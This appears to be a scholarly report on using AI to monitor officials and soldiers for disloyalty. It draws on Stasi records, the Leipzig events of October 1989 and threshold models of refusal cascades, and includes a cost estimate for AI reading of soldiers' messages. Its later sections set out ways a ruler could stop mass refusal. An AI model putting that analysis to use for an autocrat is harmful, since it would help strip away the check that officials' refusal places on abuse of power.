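# AI monitoring of officials and soldiers as a substitute for their loyalty

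## Why rulers need willing officials and soldiers, and what AI monitoring could change

Loyalty monitoring means watching a state's own officials, soldiers or police to find or deter disloyalty, whereas mass surveillance covers the general population. Governments have monitored loyalty for about as long as they have had armies and clerks, mostly through informers. Artificial intelligence (AI) software can now read and compare far more records about a government's staff than any team of inspectors could. If that works well enough, a ruler could get obedience from officials and soldiers who do not wish to obey, without replacing them. The need for willing staff, an old limit on political power, would then weaken.

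*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a study of how a small group might use AI to seize a state, points out that even dictators depend on other people. Soldiers supply the force, civil servants carry out the decisions, and a broad workforce produces the wealth. Any of these people can refuse, stall, leak or defect, and the refusal check is the limit this places on a ruler's power.

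### The forms refusal takes

Open refusal is the easiest form to see. In October 1973 President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor who was investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned instead, and so did his deputy, but the next official in line did what Nixon asked. Davidson and colleagues cite the episode, which Americans call the Saturday Night Massacre, as an example of officials refusing an order they thought unethical. It also shows a weakness in the check, since a ruler who can keep going down the list needs only one willing person. (Nixon's victory was short: the public outcry forced him to accept a new prosecutor within weeks.)

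An official can stall quietly by accepting the order, then asking for a legal opinion, waiting for a signature, or sending the file to the wrong office. A leaker passes the order to a newspaper, a court or a legislator. Both want to keep their jobs, so they need to be able to deny what they did.

Defection means going over to a rival. In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, the political scientist Gunitsky (2026) notes that the Praetorian Guard, the Roman emperor's bodyguard, could replace Nero without killing him, by abandoning him for someone else. Soldiers can also help bring down a ruler by standing aside, which requires even less of them. Davidson and colleagues note that 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and that ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Forces of that size win only if the rest of the army stays in its barracks,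 whether from fear of bloodshed, confusion about what is happening, a belief that the public backs the plotters, or inertia.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how AI could erode human influence over economies, cultures and states, describes two ways in which a government's reliance on its security forces ties it to human interests. Units and individuals can refuse particular orders. The government also cannot antagonise its security forces too much, or do too much harm to the part of the population from which it recruits them, because those forces can overthrow it or let somebody else do so. This second constraint works even if nobody refuses an order. A ruler who expects the army to resist an order may never give it, so a lack of recorded refusals is poor evidence that the check is weak.

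The freedom that lets officials block unlawful orders also lets them sabotage an elected government's lawful programme, and it lets officers stage a coup. Officials can also use it to hide theft and idleness. Any government therefore has legitimate reasons to watch its staff, but a system bought to catch embezzlers may also catch officials who stall on principle.

### Coup-proofing and the price of loyalty

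Rulers have long tried to protect themselves against their subordinates. Measures to stop the armed forces from seizing power are called coup-proofing. They typically include rival units that can check one another, informers in the ranks, and purges, in which many officials or officers are removed on suspicion of disloyalty. Gunitsky describes foreign guards as the oldest method. The Byzantine emperors had the Varangian Guard, and in 2011 the crown prince of Abu Dhabi paid a company belonging to the American security contractor Erik Prince half a billion dollars to build a foreign battalion for putting down internal revolts. Guards recruited abroad have fewer local friends and relatives whom they might hesitate to use force against, and no local following to lead in a coup.

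Coup-proofing takes away some of a state's ability to do other things. Rival units coordinate badly in a war, and a purge of suspects also removes experience. Scholars of autocracy call the underlying problem the trade-off between loyalty and competence, because a general who wins wars and has the affection of the troops is also best placed to start a coup. Dictators have therefore tended to promote mediocrities, or "crackpots and fools" in the philosopher Hannah Arendt's phrase, which Gunitsky quotes. As a result, their states govern badly and handle crises even worse.

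Much of this trade-off comes from a lack of information. A ruler passes over able generals because nobody can tell in advance which of them are loyal. If someone could, the ruler could keep the loyal ones and dismiss the rest without making the army less skilled. Loyalty monitoring is therefore much more valuable to an autocrat than the number of plotters it catches would suggest.

### Watching people or replacing them

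Gunitsky, who developed the argument with the security technologist Bruce Schneier, describes two ways AI might free an autocrat from the trade-off. One is monitoring, where the ruler keeps human subordinates but tracks them better. For example, if an official in the provinces starts to spend money differently or keep an unusual calendar, software could alert the ruler, who would no longer depend on informers with their own agendas. The other is substitution, where machines take over the work and no subordinate is left to betray the ruler. The head of the Russian state broadcaster RT has said that some of its news anchors do not exist, and that one advantage is that nobody can arrest them. In 2025, Russia's digital development minister said that AI could replace about half of the country's officials. In 2026, the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would take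 over half of federal government operations within two years.

This report is about using AI to monitor officials and soldiers, but in practice that overlaps with using AI to replace them. A state that automates half of its offices still has to trust the staff in the other half, and a smaller staff costs less to monitor. Monitoring and automation also both leave the ruler dependent on the engineers who run the systems.

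Most writing on AI and the refusal check has focused on AI replacing officials and soldiers. Davidson and colleagues warn that if AI systems, and eventually robot soldiers, all obey one person, a head of state will no longer have to win over employees who might refuse or blow the whistle. They worry especially about bodies meant to restrain the executive, such as electoral commissions. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to automate much of the security apparatus. They observe that AI systems, if their owners can control them, do not build independent power bases or defy authority out of personal conviction. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, a later post from Forethought, the research group that published the coup study, describes soldiers and bureaucrats who refuse orders or deliberately delay them as part of what holds a government to account. It gives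 the South Korean commanders of 2024 as an example and warns that AI could replace such people.

These works mostly discuss surveillance of political opponents and of civil unrest that a state might predict and shut down, rather than of the state's own officials and soldiers. The coup study comes closest in a footnote, which says that an important part of staging a coup today is working out which people would support it, and that a reliable way to tell which AI systems would go along would make an attempt much less risky. By the same reasoning, a reliable way to tell which military officers would go along would also reduce the risk.

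Davidson and colleagues, who emphasize replacing people with AI, assume systems that outperform the best human experts in fields such as weapons development and strategy, and that can control robots able to do a soldier's job. Monitoring requires only software that can link and interpret records, and access to those records. A government could therefore use monitoring to make officials and soldiers less able to refuse orders well before it could field an automated army. Governments that will never build such an army could do the same.

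Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, argues that civil servants are a neglected source of democratic resilience, because their partial autonomy lets them resist abuses of state power. They have this autonomy because politicians cannot perfectly observe what they want or do. Nagawa argues that AI is making them easier to observe. States now collect more data on their own officials, and AI tools can merge and analyse records that used to sit in separate systems, so illiberal leaders can identify and punish large numbers of officials they think disloyal. She argues that legislators need to update the rules that protect bureaucratic autonomy, which were written when records were scattered.

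Her argument covers both watching behaviour and estimating preferences. Watching behaviour lets a ruler catch people as they stall or leak. Estimating preferences would let the ruler move anyone likely to do so out of the way before giving an order, or give the order to someone more likely to obey. Preferences are harder to observe, because officers may not know how they will respond until the order to fire arrives. In that case, no earlier record of their messages or movements could show what they would do.

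### When a person refuses

Economists have analysed crime since the 1960s with a simple rule that also fits disobedience. Let V be what refusing is worth to the person, counting everything from a clear conscience to a good name under the next government. Let p be the chance that the ruler catches the refusal, and L the loss that the punishment would inflict. The person refuses when

V > p × L

Monitoring can be far from perfect and still change what an official does, provided that it raises the chance of detection enough. Suppose a colonel is ordered to prepare a list of protesters for arrest and wants to stall. Stalling is worth 10 units to her, and dismissal and prison would be a loss of 50. If her superiors catch one staller in ten, the expected punishment is 0.1 × 50 = 5, which is less than 10, so she stalls. If the ministry then installs software that compares how long each officer takes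 over each order, and the chance of detection rises to three in ten, the expected punishment becomes 15 and she compiles the list. Her decision changes once the chance of detection passes two in ten, where the expected punishment equals the value of stalling.

Besides raising the chance of detection, AI could make punishment faster. Suppose a case takes a year to come to judgment and the colonel thinks the ruler has only an even chance of staying in power that long. The colonel's expected loss falls from 15 to 7.5, and she stalls again. If the software assembles the evidence in a day, her expected loss returns to almost 15. Speed also makes refusal less effective, since an officer whom the ministry replaces within the hour has caused little delay.

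Finally, monitoring can work by changing what the colonel believes, because her choice depends on her own estimate of p, the probability of being caught. If the system catches one staller in ten but she thinks it catches three, she obeys because of its reputation rather than its actual capability. An essay excerpt from CNAS (2020), an American think tank, describes this effect among ordinary citizens: once people learn to assume that software is reading their messages and tracking their movements, they change their behaviour and the regime needs less physical repression. Officials may be harder to fool, because some of them run the systems and know how well they work.

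The rule also shows which kinds of refusal monitoring can deter. Someone who refuses openly has already accepted that p is 1, so better detection adds no deterrent. Monitoring has the most effect on stalling and leaking, which depend on a low p. If refusing is worth 60 to somebody and the worst punishment is a loss of 50, even certain detection won't deter that person, and the ruler can only find and remove them beforehand. The rule also leaves out the influence of other people. Each refusal can make the next person more willing to refuse, which is how a refusal cascade begins, and the colonel's estimate of p will drop quickly if she hears that half of her regiment is stalling too.

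Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, objects that even an autocrat with excellent surveillance still relies on enforcers to coerce people, and those enforcers can themselves shirk, defect or disobey. In the colonel's case, suppose that the software flags three stallers in ten but the military police act on only six flags in ten. Her expected punishment is then 0.3 × 0.6 × 50 = 9, which is too little to deter her, so she stalls. This is a good objection, but it is weaker than it may seem, because the ruler can also monitor the military police and needs far fewer reliable people to punish a handful of officers than to put down a crowd. How much of Nagawa's argument holds depends on whether the enforcers are easier to keep loyal than the people they police.

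### The errors of a loyalty test

Monitoring software will miss some disloyal officials and soldiers and accuse some innocent ones. According to *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, a regime can only decide which type of error it would rather tolerate. The article calls this "the autocrat's calibration dilemma" and argues that more data and better engineering do not remove it, because real threats are rare, people adapt to surveillance, and bureaucrats and party loyalists have reasons to manipulate the figures.

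The base rate is the share of the screened group that is disloyal. The detection rate of such a test is the share of disloyal people it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of loyal people it flags. Precision is the share of flagged people who are disloyal. If the base rate is low, precision can be very low even when the detection rate is good, a known problem in American screening for disloyal insiders.

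False positives waste good officers and also weaken deterrence, because the colonel's restraint depends on how much more likely she is to be punished if she stalls than if she obeys. If her chance of punishment is 30 per cent when she stalls, as before, but 15 per cent when she obeys, stalling adds only 7.5 to her expected loss. That is less than the 10 that stalling is worth to her, so she stalls.

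## What it cost East Germany to watch its own army

Raising the chance of catching a disloyal soldier used to take a great many people. East Germany, the communist state that existed from 1949 to 1990, left unusually full records of how many. Its Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, was a secret police force and foreign intelligence service. The Stasi's Main Department I watched the army and the border troops, and its staffing gives a baseline for how many people loyalty monitoring required before software could do any of the reading.

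The Stasi formed the department in December 1951, according to the Stasi-Mediathek, the online collection of the Stasi Records Archive. It covered the defence ministry and all the forces under it, from command staffs to border troops. Inside the army it was called "Administration 2000", and its staff were called liaison officers. They had offices at the headquarters of army and border units, according to Wenzel's *Die Grenztruppen der DDR und die Schleusungen des MfS*, a study of how the Stasi smuggled agents across the border. Because the head of the department answered to a deputy minister of state security, the army's commanders had no authority to give the liaison officers orders, ask them to account for their work, or call off an inquiry into the commanders' own staff.

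The army also had political officers, but they belonged to its chain of command, while the Stasi worked covertly from outside it (book review from the Bundesvereinigung Opfer der NS-Militärjustiz, an association for victims of Nazi military justice, 2012).

### How many people watched how many

In 1986 the department was responsible for just under 300,000 soldiers and civilian employees. In 1989 it had 2,223 posts, or one for about every 135 people watched. Half of those posts were for officers who ran informers, so each of these officers covered about 270 people. In 1987 the department had 22,585 informers, one for every 13 people watched. At that rate, a company of 100 soldiers would have had seven or eight informers.

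The better-known ratios describe the whole country. The Stasi-Mediathek gives one informer for every 89 citizens in 1989. The historian Gieseke's handbook on the Stasi, *Anatomie der Staatssicherheit*, counts 91,015 full-time employees on 31 October 1989. In a population of about 16 million (DW, *Citizen Spies*, 2008), that was one employee for every 176 people.

| | Army and border troops | Whole population |
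|---|---|---|
| People per full-time Stasi post | about 135 | about 176 |
| People per informer | about 13 | 89 |

The Stasi had only slightly more full-time staff per person in the army than in the country at large, but nearly seven times as many informers per person. Most of the extra surveillance of soldiers therefore came from other soldiers, who also had their ordinary duties.

These ratios are approximate because they combine figures from different years, and some of the department's informers were neither soldiers nor civilian employees of the army. Some of its staff had other work too, such as the units Wenzel describes that spied on West German forces up to 50 kilometres beyond the border. The national figure for full-time staff also needs care because it includes guards, typists, medical staff and students. Gieseke finds that only about 51 per cent of full-time staff did operational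 work in the broad sense.

Dividing the number of informers by the number of handlers' posts gives about 20 informers per handler. That looks plausible, because Bürgerkomitee Dresden (1992), a citizens' committee that analysed the Stasi's Dresden branch, found that officers there usually ran between 15 and 30.

### From a remark in the barracks to a sanction

According to the Stasi-Mediathek, most informers across East Germany agreed to work with the Stasi out of conviction, fewer did so for money, and fewer still because of blackmail. More than half belonged to the ruling party, quite a few were rising in society, and the average informer worked with the Stasi for six to ten years or longer. Networks were harder to maintain in the army because conscripts served for only 18 months, so a handler who relied on them had to keep finding new ones.

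The Stasi sometimes brought an informer into the army from civilian life, and in one case this took two of its offices and a draft board. Zwie-Gespräch (1995), a journal about the Stasi's legacy, reproduces the plan. A district office had an informer close to a suspect and the suspect's girlfriend. The draft board told the informer to expect a call-up in November 1985 as a construction soldier, the form of service open to conscripts who refused to carry weapons. The call-up made his supposed opposition to the state look genuine and strengthened the suspect's trust in him. The district office then agreed with Main Department I on how to run him inside the construction unit, while keeping him registered as its own informer.

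Handlers wanted informers to report on the army's general condition as well as name plotters. Amm, Graessler and Schwarz (1972), in a dissertation for the Stasi's own college, wrote that lead informers, who supervised other informers, should report on combat readiness, the "political-moral" condition of the troops, and whether units were meeting their political and military training goals. They were also to report personal weaknesses that an enemy could exploit, and suspicious contacts among people with access to secrets. Any army's leaders would want to know much of this. An informer could describe, in the same report, a commander who hid poor training results from the ministry and a soldier who doubted the party.

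A report led to a formal case only if an officer thought it serious enough. Guideline 1/76, which the Stasi-Mediathek summarises, governed the fullest kind of case file, the "operational case". Most such cases began with a hint that someone had broken East German criminal law. Officers then asked about the person's family, friends and colleagues, gathered further information, and wrote a plan of measures. The plan could include *Zersetzung* ("decomposition"), covert methods for unsettling opponents.

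Other branches took over when the Stasi wanted to arrest and prosecute someone. One handled arrests, another ran the prisons, and a third, the investigation department, had a section for military offences. At the end of 1988 the investigation department had 489 staff at headquarters. Main Department I's 2,223 posts don't include them, so the ratio of one post to 135 people understates how many staff the whole process required.

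Muehle (1988), in a thesis for the same college, describes the steps that followed a desertion from a border regiment. Investigators consulted the regiment's Main Department I unit, which already held material on the deserter, and read the service record. Informers then helped find witnesses and gauge the mood in the deserter's unit, and could also try to change that mood. Muehle treats desertion as something that might spread, a sensible fear if each refusal makes the next one easier.

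Despite this effort, the department had few cases. In 1988 it was working on 59 operational cases and 312 "operational personal checks", a lesser kind of inquiry into an individual. These 371 inquiries amounted to about one for every 800 people watched, or one for every 61 informers. Few soldiers may have been disloyal, or fear of informers may have kept them quiet. The department may also have missed disloyal people, and the regime's failure to use force in Leipzig in October 1989 is a reason to take that possibility seriously.

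### Why human informers are unreliable

An informer whose standing depends on being useful has a reason to report something even in a quiet month. One who dislikes a sergeant can exaggerate what the sergeant said. The handler wasn't there, so checking the story takes an officer's time or a second informer who was. Handlers also have a reason not to check closely, because an informer who produces nothing reflects badly on the person who recruited them.

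The Stasi took the Soviet secret police as its model, and the Soviet case shows that this kind of monitoring can produce its own evidence of disloyalty. From the civil war onwards, the Soviet secret police kept "special departments" in the Red Army that, like the Stasi, ran informers in the ranks and did not answer to the army's commanders. During Stalin's purge of 1937 and 1938, these departments arrested officers, and interrogators extracted confessions that named more officers. The army discharged more than 30,000 officers in those two years and had taken back roughly a third of them by 1940.

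Informers can also stay silent together. A Stasi report from January 1962, reproduced by the Stasi-Mediathek, analyses 380 desertions from the armed forces. Of these deserters, 110 fled in 52 groups, each with at least two people who knew of the plan and did not report it in time to stop it. In most groups, one soldier had persuaded the others. To deter silence, military prosecutors jailed eight riot police for failing to report desertions. But such punishment can backfire, because it gives someone who has already kept quiet for a week good reason to stay quiet.

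Membership of loyal organisations was little help in finding deserters. The same report records that 284 of the 380 belonged to the party's youth league and that 52 were members or candidate members of the party. A commander who trusted every member of the youth league would have overlooked about three quarters of the deserters. Without the membership rate among soldiers who stayed, however, these figures cannot show whether members were less likely to desert.

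The Stasi was also overloaded. It had expanded its checks on border troops, but according to the report, officers could not individually vet all the new soldiers going to the border. This happened when vetting mattered most. The border command had 27 group desertions after the Berlin Wall went up on 13 August 1961, compared with 18 before.

The Stasi also had to monitor its own staff. Its investigation department had a section for offences by Stasi employees, and Main Department I watched the Stasi's guard regiment until 1986. Gieseke describes strict political and personal requirements for every employee, including kitchen staff. Between 1968 and 1982 the ministry's workforce grew by 123 per cent, while the department that managed its personnel grew by 406 per cent. In 1983 the minister, Erich Mielke, ordered a halt to growth, mainly for economic reasons, but he added that a large staff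 increased the security risks. The order had little effect at first, and the workforce did not stop growing until 1987.

Oversight from above was weak too. Gieseke notes that Stasi officers on special assignment staffed the office in the ruling party's central committee that was supposed to supervise the Stasi. In 1986 the number of senior Stasi posts over which the party's security department had a say fell from 94 to 37.

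### What it would cost to have AI do the reading

Suppose a state today wanted to read everything that 300,000 soldiers and civilian employees write, plus transcripts of their phone calls. AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text usually a little shorter than a word. The estimate below uses the prices OpenAI set for GPT-5 in August 2025, which were $1.25 per million tokens read and $10 per million tokens written. Everything else in the table is an assumption.

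| Item | Assumption per person per day | Total per day |
|---|---|---|
| Messages and transcripts | 5,000 words, at 1.5 tokens per word | 2.25 billion tokens |
| Instructions and notes from the person's file | 2,500 tokens | 0.75 billion tokens |
| The model's reasoning and verdict | 500 tokens | 0.15 billion tokens |
| Cost of reading | 10,000 tokens at $1.25 per million | $3,750 |
| Cost of writing | 500 tokens at $10 per million | $1,500 |

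The total is $5,250 a day, or about $1.9 million a year. That is a little over $6 a year for each person watched.

A human reading the same text at 250 words a minute for seven hours a day would get through 105,000 words, the output of 21 people. The state would therefore need about 14,300 readers on duty every day, or about 23,700 on the payroll if each worked 220 days a year. At $40,000 a year each, including overheads, they would cost about $950 million a year, roughly 500 times as much as the model.

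The model would still be much cheaper than human readers if its price were far higher or their wages far lower. At ten times the price, the model would cost $19 million a year, about a fiftieth of the readers' wages. If the state could hire readers for $5,000 a year each, they would still cost about 60 times as much as the model at its original price.

Nobody would hire 23,700 readers. That is more than ten times the number of posts in Main Department I, and any of them might leak, be careless or sympathise with the soldiers. The Stasi relied on informers partly because it could not listen to everyone. The model's annual bill would pay for 48 of the department's officers at $40,000 each, about 2 per cent of its staff. For that money a state could have every message read, in addition to the work its officers and informers already do, and it would have to trust a few engineers instead of thousands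 of readers.

The estimate covers only reading, and it assumes that the model can recognise disloyalty in what soldiers write. The state must also collect the text, which may mean issuing phones, tapping networks, or forcing companies to hand over messages, and then storing it all securely. Soldiers who know about the system can say the important things in person, where an informer might hear them but a program that reads messages would not. Somebody must also punish the people the system finds, and those enforcers may not be reliable either, as Lian's objection to surveillance in general suggests.

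Checking the alerts could easily cost more than running the model. Suppose the model flags one person in a thousand each day. That makes 300 alerts a day, or 109,500 a year. If each takes an officer one working day to check, the state needs about 500 officers, who cost $20 million a year, ten times as much as the model. And one day is little time to question someone's colleagues and look into their family. Main Department I had 2,223 posts and was working on 371 cases in 1988, so a state with a similar staff would have to ignore most of the alerts, check them superficially, or let software decide which soldiers to punish.

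## Leipzig, October 1989: how hidden disloyalty turns into open refusal

On Monday 9 October 1989, about 8,000 members of the East German security forces assembled in Leipzig to stop a demonstration against the government. More than 70,000 people marched, and the forces let them pass. The Berlin Wall fell a month later. East Germany's more than half a million soldiers, police, Stasi staff and militia members did not save the regime (Niemetz 2020). The Stasi had spent decades monitoring these forces for disloyalty, so the evening is a good test of what such monitoring can achieve.

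### The orders and the people who had to carry them out

Leipzig's Monday demonstrations grew out of prayers for peace at St Nicholas's Church. About 5,000 people marched on 25 September, and the police did nothing. A week later between 8,000 and 20,000 marched, and the police used truncheons, dogs and water cannon. On 8 October Erich Honecker, who led the ruling party and the state, told regional party leaders to prevent any further unrest "from the outset".

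Leipzig's police chief, Gerhard Straßenburg, planned to keep people from gathering, according to Hertle's *Mit polizeilichen Mitteln ist dieser Erscheinung nicht mehr zu begegnen* (1999). If that failed, his forces were to split the march, surround the separate groups and arrest the ringleaders. Thomas Ahbe gives more detail in his introduction to *Redefreiheit* (2014), a collection of that autumn's public debates published by Germany's federal agency for civic education (bpb). Several companies of riot police were to attack the head of the march with truncheons before it reached the main station, and armoured vehicles would help them push people into the side streets. Two fire engines carried dyed water so that officers could recognise anyone who got away. The police expected 50,000 demonstrators and had room for 760 prisoners.

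Ahbe counts 3,100 police, eight companies of workers' militia and 1,500 soldiers in reserve. Hertle's total of 8,000 also includes Stasi combat units.

Many of these people did not want the job. Ahbe quotes a riot police conscript who had helped clear a square on 2 October. His superiors had told him to expect rowdies, but he saw ordinary people of all ages, including a woman who stood weeping in front of him with toys in her shopping bags. His unit's commander reported that the men had been very ready for action but felt "great aversion" to such operations. Most of them thought they might break up the gatherings but could not solve a political problem.

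The workers' militia, a part-time force of factory employees, was less reliable. It had about 200,000 members across the country, most of them in the ruling party. According to the introduction to the Stasi Mediathek's *Einschätzung der Einsatzbereitschaft der Kampfgruppen bei der Aktion "Jubiläum 40"* (1989), a Stasi assessment of the militia's readiness, many members had objected early that year to training for street fighting, and the authorities had to drop the plan. In October many resigned or refused to act "against colleagues". On 9 October only one militia battalion in Leipzig turned out at full strength, and Hertle puts turnout in five other companies at between 40 and 58 per cent. The absent members had stayed at home or changed sides.

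The top local commanders also had doubts. When the city's party, police, army and Stasi chiefs met at 7.30 that morning, the army's general said that his companies barely knew how to use truncheons. The Stasi's district chief thought that force could no longer push the demonstrations back. He also said later that he had forbidden his staff on the streets to carry weapons, against his minister's orders. No minutes of the meeting survive, so historians depend on interviews with participants, who afterwards had good reason to remember themselves as moderate.

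But reluctant police can still obey. On 7 October, five days after the conscript cried, police in Leipzig attacked a smaller crowd much more violently and arrested 210 people, compared with 20 on 2 October. Ahbe quotes the explanation that their fear on 2 October had turned into aggression.

### What happened that evening, and what remains in dispute

The march began to form between 6.15 and 6.30 pm. At 6.35 Straßenburg got permission from the interior minister in Berlin to protect his own forces instead of attacking. Helmut Hackenberg, the acting head of the regional party, then ordered the forces to take no action unless demonstrators attacked them. Hackenberg had also telephoned Egon Krenz, the member of the party leadership responsible for security, to ask whether to break up the march at the station as planned. By the time Krenz called back, the marchers had passed the station.

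Hertle concludes that the size of the crowd broke the forces' will to act. The interior ministry's chief of staff, watching live pictures in Berlin, saw no way to push so many people off the ring road. There were about nine demonstrators for every member of the security forces, so even a wholly loyal force might have failed to clear the road without using guns.

Accounts differ on how much Berlin decided. *9 October in Leipzig*, a page from a German exhibition on the revolution, reports that the forces had no orders from Berlin to intervene and withdrew, while Hertle writes that the interior minister in Berlin approved the switch to self-protection. Both can be true, because the minister had answered a question from the police while the party leadership had not yet answered Hackenberg. Krenz's supporters soon credited him with preventing bloodshed, a claim the Los Angeles Times (1989) called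 controversial that December. By Hertle's account, Krenz deserves little credit for the decision in Leipzig because he called back too late.

It is also unclear whether anyone had ordered the forces to shoot. An early account in *The Triumph of Nonviolence in Leipzig (October 9, 1989)*, from German History in Documents and Images, leaves that question open but argues that it hardly matters, because Honecker's secret Order 8/89 had already told the authorities to prevent hostile actions "offensively". A man who says he drafted the order replied in RotFuchs (2015), a socialist magazine, that it dealt with Berlin, though he had an interest in saying so. But Ahbe writes that Leipzig's commanders discussed that morning how to carry it out.

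The commanders never ordered the attack on 9 October, so nobody can know how many police would have obeyed. Hertle describes no refusal to fire that night, although people often tell the story that way. Some police probably did refuse to beat demonstrators at some point that month. In late October the opposition newsletter telegraph (1989) wrote that nobody knew what had happened to riot police who had refused in Berlin and Leipzig, and it mentioned an unconfirmed report that a court had convicted an entire company.

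### Preference falsification and thresholds

The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" to mean publicly showing support one does not privately feel. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) argues that people who dislike their government hide it for as long as the opposition looks weak. If a minor event makes the opposition look slightly stronger, a few people stop hiding their dislike, which makes the opposition look stronger still. A government that seemed unshakeable can then quickly lose its support. In an interview with the political scientist Mounk, Kuran adds that people dislike falsifying their preferences and suffer for it, so an officer who praises the party every week may be eager to stop.

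*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) shows how to calculate how far such a process will go. A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does. The paper's main example is riots, where joining becomes safer as the crowd grows because the police are less likely to catch any one person.

A soldier's threshold, the number of others who must refuse before the soldier does, might come from the rule V > p × L, under which a person refuses if the value of refusing (V) exceeds the chance of punishment (p) times the loss from it (L). Suppose the military police can punish only one refuser, chosen at random, and the punishment is a loss of 50. If n others have already refused, the next soldier to refuse has a 1/(n + 1) chance of being punished. A soldier to whom refusing is worth 10 will refuse once 50/(n + 1) falls below 10, which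 first happens when n is 5, so this soldier's threshold is 5. If the police can punish two people, the threshold rises to 10, and in a unit of ten the soldier never refuses because there are only nine others.

Now suppose an officer orders ten soldiers with thresholds of 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 to fire on a crowd. All of them would refuse if enough others did, but nobody will go first, so the officer sees ten obedient soldiers. Then one of the two soldiers with a threshold of 1 sees his sister in the crowd, and his threshold drops to 0. He refuses. The other soldier with a threshold of 1 has now seen one refusal and joins him, the soldier with a threshold of 2 has seen two, and so on until all ten have refused, even though only the first soldier's threshold changed.

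Granovetter gives a similar example in the other direction. In a crowd of 100 with thresholds from 0 to 99, everyone riots, but if the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, only one person would riot. He warns against inferring what individuals want from what the group did, and that warning applies to anyone who judges a unit's loyalty by its record. If an army has equal numbers of soldiers with each threshold from 0 to 9 and fills its ten-person units at random, about 35 per cent of units (0.9 to the tenth power) will have nobody with a threshold of 0. Those units would all obey completely, although most of their members would have joined a refusal that somebody else started.

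### Four ways for monitoring to stop a cascade

The table starts from the unit in which all ten refuse and shows the effect of several changes.

| Change | Thresholds | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 9 | 10 |
| Ruler removes the soldier with threshold 0 | 1 to 9 | 0 |
| Ruler removes the soldier with threshold 3 | 0, 1, 2 and 4 to 9 | 3 |
| Every threshold rises by one | 1 to 10 | 0 |
| Two groups of five cannot see each other | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 1 |

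Removing the right person can be enough to prevent mass refusal. A ruler therefore gains more from identifying the few who would refuse first than from a long list of grumblers. However, removing a popular soldier may anger the others. If their anger lowers every remaining threshold by one, the nine soldiers left have thresholds from 0 to 8, and all nine refuse.

More certain or harsher punishment raises thresholds across the unit. It may not stop a soldier who would refuse whatever the punishment, but it can keep others from joining. If one threshold stays at 0 and the other nine each rise by one, only one soldier refuses. AI could also remove the protection soldiers get from refusing in large numbers. In the calculation above, thresholds exist because the military police can punish only so many people. Software that automatically stopped the pay of everyone who refused would keep p the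 same however many joined in, although imprisoning them would still require cells and guards.

A third method is to keep soldiers from seeing one another refuse. Slee (2012), in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*, explains that cascade models treat protest as an assurance game, in which people act if they are confident that others will, so protest is easier when people can communicate easily. By the same logic, a ruler should be able to make refusal harder by jamming phones or keeping units apart. A computer simulation in *Wenn Du gehst, geh ich auch!* points the same way, because simulated societies in which people moved around less underestimated the potential for political change. Granovetter's simulations suggest that cascades are fragile even without a censor. When people in a crowd of 100 paid more attention to friends than to strangers, the most common outcome was a single rioter,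 although all 100 would otherwise have rioted. But an army cannot isolate its units for long without losing the ability to coordinate them, and soldiers in the same street can see each other even if their phones are jammed.

Finally, a ruler can make soldiers believe that somebody is watching them. This deters each of them and also stops them from confiding in each other, so each one expects to be alone in refusing. In *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?*, Lohmann (1997) models how much this expectation can matter. Ten people can overthrow a regime if at least three of them revolt. Success is worth 1 to each of the ten, and each person privately knows how much they would lose by revolting, from 0 to 1. People revolt if the chance that their own participation makes the revolt succeed is greater than that loss.

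The model has three equilibria, or patterns of behaviour that make sense for everyone if everyone expects them. In the first, nobody revolts. In the second, each person revolts with a probability of about 3.6 per cent, which gives a chance of about 0.5 per cent that at least three of the ten revolt and bring down the regime. In the third, those figures are about 28 per cent and 57 per cent. The people and what they stand to lose by revolting are the same in all three. If three refusals are enough to stop an order, a ruler who convinces soldiers that their comrades would all obey may never have to punish anyone.

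### Would better monitoring have worked?

Monitoring gives people a reason to misrepresent their views, which makes the data less reliable. Suppose 30 soldiers in a company of 100 dislike the regime and ten of them complain about it in messages. The ministry installs software that reads the messages, and a month later only one soldier complains. The ministry cannot tell whether the other nine have changed their minds or stopped writing down what they think. It has also lost most of the examples that could be used to train the software to recognize disloyalty.

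The East German authorities also received a good deal of honest information that the party leadership ignored. The conscript's superiors regularly ordered his unit to write down their opinions, and he says the soldiers wrote that people should be allowed to demonstrate. Their commander passed on the aversion he had heard. According to an edition of the Stasi's reports from the Bundesarchiv, Germany's federal archive, from September 1989 those reports described even the people the regime relied on most, and many party members, as critical of the leadership. Ahbe writes that on 8 October Krenz asked for Stasi staff to be told that the party leadership had not been listening to them. Honecker could have ignored reports from an AI system just as easily.

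Even a ruler who listened would find that loyalty can change within days. After 2 October, Stasi officers noted that militia members no longer believed what they had been told about the demonstrators, because they had watched them march past in good order. By 7 October, the police had become more willing to use violence. By 9 October, about half the militia members in several companies were missing. A loyalty score from 1 October would have needed several revisions by then.

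In *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*, Susanne Lohmann (1994) studies 42 Monday demonstrations held in Leipzig between 1989 and 1991. She interprets them as an informational cascade, in which the protests revealed hidden facts about the regime. In Granovetter's account of riots, numbers matter because they make joining safer. In Lohmann's account people also learn something, and a harsher punishment does not make them forget it. The same reasoning could apply to soldiers who watch other soldiers refuse. If so, it matters who refuses. The rest of the unit would learn very little from the refusal of a known malcontent, but a lot from that of a sergeant whom everybody considers loyal. Screening is good at removing malcontents, but it would not identify that sergeant as a risk.

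Predicting a cascade may be close to impossible. Granovetter considers a crowd of 100 in which each person riots once enough others have, and these thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If the standard deviation of the thresholds is just under 12.2, about six people riot, and if it is just above, nearly everyone does. No monitoring system could measure soldiers' willingness to refuse that precisely. But a ruler who only wants to prevent a cascade can be much less precise, because frightening everybody or separating units works without knowing anyone's threshold. The unpredictability of cascades is therefore a better argument against early-warning software than against deterrence.

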